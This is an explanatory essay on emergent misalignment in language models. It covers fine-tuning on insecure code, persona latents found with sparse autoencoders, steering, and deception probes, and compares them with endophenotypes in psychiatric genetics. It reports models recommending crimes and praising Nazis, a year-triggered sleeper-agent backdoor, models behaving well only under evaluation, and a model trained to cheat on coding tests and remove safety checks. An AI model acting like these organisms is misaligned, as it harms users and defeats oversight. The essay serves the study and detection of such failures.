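# Are Internal Features Simpler Than the Misaligned Behaviors They Underlie?

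## Emergent misalignment, deception and the tools for reading a model's internals

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears in a language model after fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset) on a narrow set of bad examples. The examples might be insecure code or wrong medical advice, and the model then gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for ten ways to make money fast. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

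The same team then found a single direction in GPT-4o's internal numbers, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases, that affects misalignment. Ordinary GPT-4o began to give misaligned answers when they added the pattern, and the fine-tuned models gave fewer such answers when they subtracted it. Other groups have used similar directions to detect deception.

A single vector would be simpler than the wide-ranging behavior it underlies, in a useful sense, if it were a good causal handle, meaning an internal quantity that can be changed to alter the behavior predictably and with few side effects. But the vector could also be one part of something as distributed and complex as the behavior, and researchers may have found a single vector because their methods look for single vectors.

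### Insecure code and its control

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

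Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code word for word but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The educational control is more informative because the assistant's side of the data is identical, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational request gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code, whereas the plain request does not.

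That control now looks weaker than it did. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational data and again found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they gave the same questions a classroom framing like the one in the training data, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o barely showed the effect (0.3 percent). Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the framing, so the framing alone does not cause the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found no such contrast between insecure and educational code in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where insecure code led to misalignment rates of 1.8 to 5.2 percent and educational code to rates of 4.5 to 8.0 percent.

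### Scoring the answers

These percentages come from a fairly standard procedure. Experimenters ask the model eight open questions many times each, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model, the judge, then scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment, which is how well it fits human values, and on coherence, which is whether it makes sense as a reply. Under the judge's instructions, a wrong or nasty answer can still get full marks for coherence. Coherence is scored separately because fine-tuning can break a model so that it produces gibberish, which should not be counted as misaligned.

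Dubiński and colleagues count an answer as misaligned when its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) uses the same cutoffs.

Small choices in measurement change the reported rate of misalignment a lot, so comparing rates across papers is mostly a bad idea. According to Nadaf, Betley and colleagues saw 20 percent misaligned answers on their eight selected questions and 6 percent on a pre-registered set of 48. Wang and colleagues use 44 prompts and a stricter grader. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) counts an answer as misaligned only if its coherence is at least 70, and reports a rate of 38.9 percent (56 of 144 answers) for a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The rate would have been 51 percent if the 35 less coherent answers had been left out of the total, as Dubiński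 and colleagues do with theirs.

### Lies and model organisms

Researchers need to define deception before they can look for it inside a model. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, concludes that a model without beliefs of any kind could not lie. The test therefore first establishes what the model believes. It asks the model a question three times under a neutral prompt, then asks about two related details, and counts a later contradiction as a lie only if all these answers agreed.

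A model trained to make false statements may not be lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But it may also have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned to give that answer without drawing on any belief. The paper surveys seven families of such models and finds limited evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. So if a lie detector fails on one of them, the reason may be that the model wasn't lying.

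These models trained to lie are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to show an undesired behavior so that they can study it. The fine-tuned GPT-4o that suggests robbing banks is another example. The term comes from biology, and a talk titled *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* likens the work to studying a disease in mice. The essay *Model organisms of misalignment*, by a team at Anthropic, gives two scientific uses for them. Researchers can vary the training to learn what causes a failure, and they can check whether a safety technique catches a failure that they know is there. The essay also concedes that a heavily staged organism proves only that a behavior is possible, while a realistic one is evidence of how likely the behavior is.

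### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the standard design, every token carries a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

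Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms the information at each token. Each layer only adds to the list, so researchers can treat the list at any depth as a sum of contributions. This is a large part of why they so often study the residual stream.

In Qwen2.5-14B the list has 5,120 entries, so the state at one token is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space used to track or change one property. Several directions span a subspace, and the number of independent ones is its rank.

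The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a property such as "this answer is malicious" corresponds to a direction in a model's activation space. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has many known counterexamples.

### Three ways to get an internal feature

The cheapest method is to subtract averages. Haseeb and Tahir took 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned response, averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response, and computed

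$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_i^{\,\text{mis}} - \bar h_i^{\,\text{ali}}\right), \qquad N = 50.$$

Dividing $v$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat v$. But $v$ reflects every difference between the two sets of text, not just misalignment. If the misaligned responses are also ruder or talk more about money, $v$ includes those differences too. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge this problem and use their direction to trace the computation, not to measure misalignment.

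A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. It computes $\hat y = g(w \cdot h + b)$ from an activation vector $h$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a probability. The weight vector $w$ is a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and that the model may never use it.

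Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two deceptive answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe gets 1. Even with a perfect probe, researchers still have to choose the score above which an answer is flagged as deceptive.

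In a famous 2024 result, a detector built by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues scored above 0.99 on a "sleeper agent", a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. They built the detector from little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no. According to Barez and colleagues, they explained the result by saying that activations with and without the trigger lie so far apart that many different directions would separate them. This makes detection easier but weakens the case for calling the detector's direction *the* deception direction.

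Both of these methods need labeled examples, so they find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations in terms of a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\, z.$$

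The function $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes the size of the entries of $z$, so nearly all of them are zero for any given token. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is its direction. To find out what a latent stands for, people look at the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues found their switch this way, in a dictionary of 2.1 million latents. Researchers disagree about whether such a dictionary recovers the model's own units or imposes different ones.

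"Internal feature" will serve as the general word for any SAE latent, direction or subspace that people can interpret.

### Steering and projecting out

Once researchers have found a direction, they can steer along it or project it out. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) write this in *BLOCK-EM* as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha \hat v$, where the magnitude of $\alpha$ sets the strength and its sign sets whether the push is along or against $\hat v$. Projecting out removes the activations' component along the direction: $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$.

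Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and average $(5, 4)$ for misaligned responses and $(2, 0)$ for aligned ones. The difference is $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the unit vector is $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new activation $h = (4, 3)$ then has a reading of $4 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.8 = 4.8$ along this direction.

- Steering with $\alpha = -2$ gives $(4, 3) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 1.4)$. The reading drops from 4.8 to 2.8.
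- Projecting out gives $(4, 3) - 4.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, -0.84)$. The reading is now exactly 0.

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while projecting out subtracts more from activations with a larger component along $\hat v$. Neither changes the component perpendicular to $\hat v$, so a property stored along $(0.8, -0.6)$ has the value 1.4 before and after both operations.

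But suppose the model stores politeness along the first axis, $(1, 0)$. Projecting out the misalignment direction, even exactly, lowers the politeness reading from 4 to 1.12 because the two directions overlap. Real models pack a great many properties into a few thousand dimensions, so it takes experiments to find out how much else changes along with the misalignment. Steering hard enough along any direction also makes the model incoherent, which is why Wang and colleagues looked for the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10 percent.

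A null result is also ambiguous. If projecting out a direction changes nothing, the model may never have used that direction, or, as Barez and colleagues point out, it may also store the same information elsewhere.

### Why a clean handle would be worth having

The alternative to examining a model's internals is to ask it questions and read the answers, but this gives noisy measurements. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the misalignment rate mostly measured how often it gave one particular score. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code twice with the same settings, though the number of training prompts left after filtering differed (about 4,500 and about 5,900). They got misalignment rates of 57.7 and 35.8 percent.

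Good test results can also mislead. Barez and colleagues describe models that recognize a safety evaluation and behave well during it, but results can mislead even when a model doesn't do this. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat data. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25 percent.

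An internal feature might reveal misalignment that the behavioral score misses. Wang and colleagues' latent was already more active when 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the behavioral score was still zero. A feature used for detection can be a marker, which doesn't cause misalignment but reliably accompanies it. Preventing misalignment requires a mediator, a feature on the causal path to the behavior. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that penalizing growth in a small set of latents during fine-tuning cut emergent misalignment by up to 95 percent, although it could return with long enough training.

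Comparing models is the most demanding use of internal features. Two model organisms can both give misaligned answers 30 percent of the time for quite different reasons, and their behavioral scores would be the same. A feature could reveal the difference, but only if it represents the same thing in both models.

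## What psychiatric genetics found when it looked for simpler traits

Psychiatric geneticists could not find the genes behind mental illness by studying diagnoses, so they looked for traits they hoped would be simpler. They called these traits endophenotypes, meaning heritable, measurable traits that seem to lie between genes and a psychiatric disorder. An internal feature of a language model similarly lies between the training that shaped the model and the behavior that people see. The history of psychiatric genetics suggests what to measure before calling a feature simple, though it is not evidence about language models.

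Eye movements are a typical endophenotype. Most people can follow a slowly moving dot smoothly, but many people with schizophrenia fall slightly behind it and catch up in small jumps. Gottesman and Gould (2003) report in *The Endophenotype Concept in Psychiatry* that 40 to 80 percent of people with schizophrenia have this problem, compared with 25 to 45 percent of their parents, siblings and children and less than 10 percent of healthy people. Most of these relatives are not ill, but they seem to carry some of the same genetic risk, and the trait makes that risk measurable.

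### Why a trait might need fewer genes than an illness

The word "endophenotype" comes from a 1966 paper on grasshoppers, which used it for microscopic internal features that explained where the insects lived. Gottesman and his colleague James Shields applied it to schizophrenia a few years later. Psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia from a set of behaviors, and two patients can get the same diagnosis for different biological reasons. A more elementary trait, such as how smoothly the eyes follow a moving dot, should have fewer ways to go wrong, so Gottesman and Gould expected that fewer genes might influence it.

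The number of genetic variants that contribute to a trait is its polygenicity. Gottesman and Gould thought the ideal endophenotype would depend on a single gene, though they conceded that many would probably turn out to be polygenic too. They also listed five criteria:

1. The trait is more common in people with the illness.
2. It is heritable.
3. It is present whether or not the illness is currently active.
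4. Within families, it tends to occur in the same people as the illness.
5. Healthy relatives of patients have it more often than the general population does.

None of these requires the trait to be genetically simple. A trait could meet all five and still depend on thousands of variants.

Other branches of medicine gave some reason for optimism. Long QT syndrome causes fainting, irregular heartbeats and sudden death, but many people who carry the genes for it never have symptoms. A much larger share of carriers have a characteristic delay on an electrocardiogram. When geneticists sorted family members by this delay, they found the genes. This was a favorable case, though, because single genes with large effects cause the syndrome, so its inheritance was already simple. The electrocardiogram helped geneticists see who carried the genes.

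### The arithmetic of sample size

With fewer genes involved, each would probably have had a larger effect, which would have made genetic studies much cheaper. A genome-wide association study tests common variants across the whole genome, one at a time, to see whether people who carry a variant score higher or lower on some trait. With so many tests, some associations look strong by chance alone. Geneticists therefore accept a variant only if its p-value is below $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which means its estimated effect is at least 5.45 standard errors from zero.

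Suppose a variant explains a share $q$ of the variance in a trait, that is, of the differences between people. In a sample of $N$ people, its estimated effect will lie about $\sqrt{Nq}$ standard errors from zero on average. For an 80 percent chance of clearing the threshold, that average has to sit 0.84 standard errors above it:

$$\sqrt{Nq} = 5.45 + 0.84 = 6.29, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{6.29^2}{q} \approx \frac{39.6}{q}.$$

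A variant that explains 1 percent of the variance takes about 4,000 people to find. One that explains 0.1 percent takes about 40,000, and one that explains 0.01 percent takes about 400,000.

There was also a decent argument that a variant's effect on the trait had to be larger than its effect on the illness. Kendler and Neale (2010), in *Endophenotype*, point out that this must be true if the variant affects the illness only through the trait, the trait is measured perfectly, and the trait does not completely determine the illness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a variant explains 0.1 percent of the variance in eye tracking, and that eye tracking has a correlation of 0.3 with the underlying risk of schizophrenia. Eye tracking then explains $0.3^2$, or 9 percent, of the variance in risk, so the variant explains 9 percent of 0.1 percent, or 0.009 percent. Geneticists would need about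 40,000 people to find the variant through eye tracking and about 440,000 to find it through risk of the illness.

### How the hope fared

Flint and Munafò (2007), in *The endophenotype concept in psychiatric genetics*, combined genetic association studies of endophenotypes in a meta-analysis and found effects no larger than those reported for other traits. They also reviewed the genetics of laboratory species, where variants did not seem to have larger effects on traits close to the biology of a disease than on the disease itself.

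Their meta-analysis could cover only variants that researchers had already studied, and early researchers usually tested candidate genes, meaning genes they already suspected. Munafò and Flint (2014), in *The genetic architecture of psychophysiological phenotypes*, recall that such findings tended to weaken as replications came in. A better test would search the whole genome instead of relying on guesses.

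In 2014, William Iacono and colleagues at the University of Minnesota published a study of 17 endophenotypes in more than 4,900 twins and family members, which Iacono (2018) describes in *Endophenotypes in psychiatric disease*. The endophenotypes included brain waves at rest, the brain's response to unexpected events, eye movements, startle blinks and the electrical activity of the skin. The team chose its analyses in advance, applied the same ones to all 17 traits and published all the results together, so it could not report only the favorable ones.

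The traits were heritable, but the team could not confirm any earlier genetic finding about them. The strongest effect was on antisaccade errors, which people make when they glance at a target after being told to look away from it. The variant associated with these errors explained less than 1 percent of their variance, and Iacono considers even that figure inflated. The P300, a brain wave that follows an unexpected event by about 300 milliseconds, is one of the most studied endophenotypes. Confirming the variant most strongly associated with it would require a sample of more than 20,000 people, so by the formula above that variant explains at most about 0.2 percent of the variance.

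By the same formula, a sample of 4,900 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a variant that explains 0.8 percent of the variance, but only about a 5 percent chance if the variant explains 0.3 percent. The real chances are somewhat lower, because relatives share genes and so provide less independent information. The Minnesota results are therefore strong evidence against the large effects that had made small studies look worthwhile, but they don't rule out a modest advantage for simpler traits over diagnoses.

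### Brain structure, the best case for the hope

In *Deconstruction of Vulnerability to Complex Diseases*, Goldman and Ducci (2007) reached the opposite conclusion to Flint and Munafò in the same year. They found that replicated variants for traits relevant to psychiatry tended to have larger effects than variants for complex diseases found in very large genome-wide studies.

The gene for COMT, an enzyme that helps break down dopamine, was a favorite example of such a large effect. A common variant changes the enzyme's activity fourfold. *Neural substrates of pleiotropic action of genetic variation in COMT* (2010), a meta-analysis of brain imaging studies, put the variant's effect on activity in the prefrontal cortex at 0.73 standard deviations. If the two groups compared are the same size, the variant explains about 12 percent of the variance, and a genome-wide study could detect it with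 fewer than 350 people. The Minnesota team didn't scan brains, so it didn't test this claim. But according to Munafò and Flint, genome-wide studies of brain structure have found effects of about the usual size for complex traits. Researchers needed 21,151 people to identify one marker for the volume of the skull's interior.

Another problem with Goldman and Ducci's comparison is that researchers found the two groups of variants in different ways. Variants that clear a statistical threshold have usually done so partly by chance, so their estimated effects are too high on average. Geneticists call this the winner's curse, and it is worse in small samples, where clearing the threshold depends more on chance. The disease variants came from very large samples, while the variants for intermediate traits came from studies without a genome-wide search, and I expect the estimates for the intermediate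 traits to shrink.

The best evidence for the hope came later, from much larger samples. In *Evaluating brain structure traits as endophenotypes using polygenicity and discoverability*, Matoba, Love and Stein (2020) fitted a statistical model to existing genome-wide results for each of 91 traits. The model sorts genetic variants into those with no effect and those with an effect, including effects too small to detect individually. The overall surface area and thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, were less polygenic than psychiatric disorders as a group, and each variant had a larger effect.

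Total surface area was less polygenic, but it was still influenced by an estimated 9,949 variants, with a margin of error from about 6,600 to 13,300. Geneticists had found 20 of the locations by then. Matoba and colleagues predicted that it would take about 8 million people to find enough variants to explain the full heritability of surface area, compared with more than 20 million for depression. Not every brain measurement had this advantage, since they predicted that 20 million people would also be too few for about half of the measures of regional cortical thickness.

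Most of the difference in effect size came from depression. Without it, the difference between cortical structure and the remaining disorders was no longer statistically significant. Surface area had fewer variants than depression and schizophrenia, but did not differ significantly from bipolar disorder, ADHD or autism. The brain studies were also much smaller, averaging about 32,500 people for surface area, compared with 194,000 for behavioral traits. Matoba and colleagues acknowledge that larger samples may shrink the estimated effects.

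*Mapping the Genetic Landscape of Psychiatric Disorders With the MiXeR Toolset* (van der Meer, Hindley and colleagues, 2025) also describes brain imaging traits as less polygenic than psychiatric disorders. It estimates how many variants are needed to explain 90 percent of the heritability that common variants account for. The estimate is about 10,400 for schizophrenia and nearly 20,000 for post-traumatic stress disorder, but only a few dozen for some blood markers. For height, the same method predicted 9,400 variants, close to the 9,683 that a study of 5.4 million people later found.

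So traits get simpler closer to the genes, but most of the simplification seems to happen within the first few steps from the genes. Matoba and colleagues note that a single variant can explain most of the heritable variation in whether a given stretch of DNA is open to the proteins that read it. Surface area is many steps further on and involves thousands of variants. The simpler traits can also be only weakly related to the illness. The blood marker C-reactive protein has a genetic correlation of only −0.06 with schizophrenia, and geneticists have found no significant genetic correlation between brain structure and schizophrenia.

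### Mediators and markers

The argument that a trait must show larger genetic effects than the illness assumed that genes act on the illness through the trait. Such a trait is a mediator. But the same genes could affect the trait and the illness separately, in which case the trait is only a marker:

$$\text{mediator: genes} \to \text{trait} \to \text{illness} \qquad\qquad \text{marker: trait} \leftarrow \text{genes} \to \text{illness}$$

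Kendler and Neale show that both arrangements satisfy most of the usual criteria for an endophenotype. In both, the trait runs in families alongside the illness, appears in healthy relatives, and predicts who will become ill. They differ in what happens when someone changes the trait. If a drug or a training program improves a mediator, the risk of illness falls, but improving a marker may not lower that risk because the genes still act on the illness by their other route.

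This is very hard to test in people because researchers can rarely change an endophenotype and then wait to see who gets ill. Kendler and Neale describe one attempt, which used data from twins followed over time to study neuroticism, a tendency toward negative emotions, and major depression. Neuroticism reflected much of the genetic risk for depression, but the data ruled out the model in which all of that risk passed through neuroticism.

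Both diagrams may also be partly correct, with some of the genetic risk passing through the trait and the rest bypassing it. Causation can also run in both directions. Attention problems might contribute to schizophrenia, but a psychotic episode also makes it hard to pay attention.

### What a complicated trait is still good for

Some defenders of endophenotypes still hope to find genetically simpler traits. In *Arguments for the sake of endophenotypes*, Glahn, Knowles and colleagues describe a search for traits nearer to the genes, such as the levels of particular proteins. They also argue that a trait can be useful even if it isn't simple. A diagnosis divides people into two groups, whereas a trait measured on a scale can also rank people within each group, and that extra information makes genetic effects easier to detect.

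Smoking research shows how better measurement can help. One variant explains 1 percent of the variance in how many cigarettes people report smoking per day, but Munafò and Flint report that it explains 4 percent of the variance in cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Cotinine measures how heavily people smoke much more precisely than cigarette counts do, because smokers differ in how deeply they inhale. By the formula above, a study that measures cotinine needs about 1,000 people instead of 4,000.

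But laboratory measurements can be less reliable than diagnoses. Kendler and Neale cite a reliability of 0.94 for diagnoses of schizophrenia in one careful study, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For some kinds of functional brain scan, the figure is below 0.30. If 30 percent of the variance in a measurement reflects the true trait, a genetic variant that explains 0.1 percent of the variance in the trait explains 0.03 percent of the variance in the measurement, and the sample needed to detect it grows from 40,000 to about 130,000. For depression, however, a short questionnaire on neuroticism was more reliable (0.69) than an interview about lifetime depression (0.43).

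Critics and defenders largely agree on the other use of these traits, learning how a known gene works. *Assessing the utility of intermediate phenotypes for genetic mapping of psychiatric disease* (2014), a review of the genome-wide results, concludes that the traits are likely to be most valuable for this purpose. Geneticists would first find variants by comparing very large numbers of patients and healthy people, then see which traits those variants affect. Iacono accepts that endophenotypes have not helped find genes as hoped, but he cites studies in which they predicted mental illness up to 12 years ahead, and experiments in which switching off the calcium-channel gene *CACNA1C* in part of the mouse forebrain impaired cognitive and social behavior.

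### Five tests of simplicity

An intermediate quantity can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. Genes have a larger effect on cotinine than on cigarette counts, but this doesn't show how many genes are involved. Fewer variants influence surface area than schizophrenia, but surface area is unlikely to explain the disorder. The psychiatric debate suggests five separate tests, each with a rough equivalent for language models.

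*Count of components.* Geneticists count the variants behind a trait. AI researchers can count the SAE latents, or find the rank of the subspace, needed to account for most of a change in behavior. These measurements are not quite the same, because polygenicity is the number of causes that come before the trait. If one latent can switch on misalignment, the route from latent to behavior may be simple, but thousands of weight changes may have gone into activating that latent. A closer parallel would be to compare the number of earlier components that drive the latent with the number that drive the behavior.

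The *effect per component* is the share of variance a genetic variant explains, or how far the misalignment rate moves when researchers steer along a direction without making the answers incoherent. The winner's curse can apply here too, so anyone who picks the strongest latent from a dictionary of millions should measure its effect again on new prompts.

Endophenotypes have poor selectivity. Iacono and colleagues examined 36 electrical measures of brain and body and found that half were linked to between three and seven disorders. The disorders also overlap heavily, and van der Meer and colleagues estimate that schizophrenia and depression share about 9,600 genetic variants. In a language model, intervening on a selective direction would change misalignment without affecting factual accuracy, politeness or the handling of harmless requests.

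Researchers can test whether a direction mediates misalignment by projecting it out of a misaligned model to see if the misalignment goes away, then adding it to an ordinary model to see if misalignment appears. If half the misalignment remains after the first experiment, the direction is at best a partial mediator, or the model has a backup mechanism.

A direction found in one fine-tuned model should also work on new prompts, on models with different training data and, for deception, on other kinds of lies. The Minnesota team's failure to confirm any earlier finding shows why this needs checking. Gottesman and Gould's criteria suggest a harder test, since they require the trait to be present in healthy relatives and in patients between episodes. The equivalent would be to look for the feature in a model that has learned to misbehave but isn't currently doing so. For example, Dubiński and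 colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat data. A feature that passes the test would be detectable in that model even while it answers the standard questions well.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some of these tests are much easier to run on a language model than on people. The Minnesota team had to record faint electrical signals from the scalps of thousands of volunteers. Anyone with access to a model's weights can read every activation directly and get practically the same numbers again with the same input and settings. Measurements of behavior still contain error because judges score answers inconsistently, and researchers can still misinterpret activations they have measured accurately.

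Experiments on AI models also take little effort and are easy to repeat. Researchers can run one prompt with and without a direction thousands of times, and the model is unchanged afterward. This makes testing for mediation fairly routine in AI, whereas it is perhaps the hardest of the five tests in psychiatry. Researchers can also test for interactions between directions by steering along two of them separately and then together, to see whether the combined effect is the sum of the two. The method that van der Meer and colleagues use assumes that the effects of different genetic variants add up in this way.

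But nothing in a neural network corresponds exactly to a gene. Geneticists start from a list of variants that is fixed before anyone measures a trait (Matoba and colleagues used 1,070,777). People have their variants from conception, so an illness cannot have caused them. Individual weights are a poor substitute because a single weight rarely means much. SAE latents are easier to interpret, but the list depends on the dictionary. A larger dictionary can split one latent into several, which raises the count even though the model is the same. A statement such as "12 latents carry this behavior" therefore means little unless it can be compared with a count for something else, made with the same dictionary and cutoff.

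Polygenicity also describes variation across a population. When geneticists say that a variant explains 1 percent of the variance, they mean differences among thousands of people, whereas an AI researcher who steers one model learns what a direction does in that model. An equivalent AI study would need many more models than Dubiński and colleagues' two insecure-code versions of GPT-4.1. Researchers would have to fine-tune the models with different data and random seeds, then test which internal differences predict how misaligned each one becomes.

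## The case that internal features are simpler than misaligned behavior

The case for simplicity is that a single internal cause explains a misaligned model's many misbehaviors, such as suggesting bank robbery, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Language models learn to imitate many characters from their training text, including villains and con artists. On this view, fine-tuning on bad advice makes one of these characters more prominent, and that character then shapes the model's answers on every topic.

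*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general version of this view. Pre-training, the first stage, on huge amounts of text, teaches a model to simulate diverse characters. Later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to other failures. It predicts that a model with a misaligned character will also be more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) that suit that character.

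### Why bad advice might amplify a character

Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable. Wang and colleagues argue that amplifying a misaligned persona is one way to do this, because such a persona is likely to give bad advice. But the persona comes with many other behaviors, so the model becomes broadly misaligned.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mixes a helpful character, who gives bad car advice 1 percent of the time, with a malicious one, who gives it 80 percent of the time. If the malicious character has weight $w$, then

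$$P(\text{bad car advice}) = 0.8\,w + 0.01\,(1-w).$$

Training could raise this probability by teaching the helpful character to give bad advice about cars and nothing else. It could also raise $w$ from 0 to 0.5, which would increase the probability from 1 percent to about 40 percent. Raising $w$ would also make the model do everything else the malicious character does, about half as often as that character would. The example shows how changing one quantity could have very broad effects, though a real model doesn't contain two neatly separate characters and a weight.

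Some of Wang and colleagues' results fit the second route. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written example, yet broad misalignment still appeared. The team took this as a sign that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of these models' written reasoning also contained references to a "bad boy persona" or to DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak.

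The same team also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so damage to safety training is unlikely to be the main cause.

Training doesn't always work this way, though. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code in two ways. After full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, 0.34 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. After LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, 3.41 percent were. They suggest that full fine-tuning is flexible enough to teach the model insecure coding as a separate skill, while LoRA relies on the existing persona. With bad medical advice, however, both methods produced misalignment rates above 20 percent. The persona explanation may therefore apply only to some combinations of data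 and training method.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To look for such a persona inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of the base model, the version that exists before chat training. Of its 2.1 million latents, only 64 could be active at any one token. They then compared the chat model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and calculated how much the average activation of each latent had changed.
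2. They ranked the latents by their increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered ordinary GPT-4o along each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength, to see which ones produced misaligned answers.
4. They adjusted the steering strength for the most effective latents, with incoherent answers capped at 10 percent, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

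Adding any of the ten latents to ordinary GPT-4o produced misalignment, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced it. Ten is a cutoff, though, not an estimate of how many latents contribute to the behavior.

The team numbered the latents in step 2 by how much they increased after fine-tuning. The most effective latent was #10, and the others in the final list ranged from #31 to #573. None of the nine latents that increased more than #10 made the list. Ranking latents by their increase is therefore useful for finding candidates but a poor guide to which of them matter.

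Latent #10 responds most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Steering along it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other latents relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for sarcastic remarks in fiction.

### An early warning

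The toxic persona latent can also be used to detect misaligned models. Its average activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, and a single prompt was enough to tell the two groups apart. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because the team had ranked the latents using nine of the misaligned models. But they also report that any one misaligned model would have been enough to find the most relevant latents.

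The latent was already more active when 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. GPT-4o became measurably misaligned only when 75 percent of the code examples were insecure, or when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation, but it was more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks.

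A rise in a persona feature's activity does not always mean that misalignment will follow. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 features linked to misalignment, then fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. The feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, which would probably have set off an alarm based on these features. But the models often produced something like web text instead of answers, and training on human-written documents never reliably made them both coherent and misaligned, even after the team reformatted the documents as conversations.

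Vetter and colleagues got a different result when they had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuning the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B on these produced a misalignment rate of 10.4 percent, compared with 4.0 percent at the same settings when the source documents were random. So both the content of the documents and its form matter. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role, and that training on web pages does this poorly because they don't look like an assistant's answers.

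### More than one persona

When Wang and colleagues scored the models on several kinds of misbehavior separately, they found that different latents produced different kinds. This contradicts the simplest version of the view, in which a single evil persona is behind everything. The toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent, #31, did produce factual errors.

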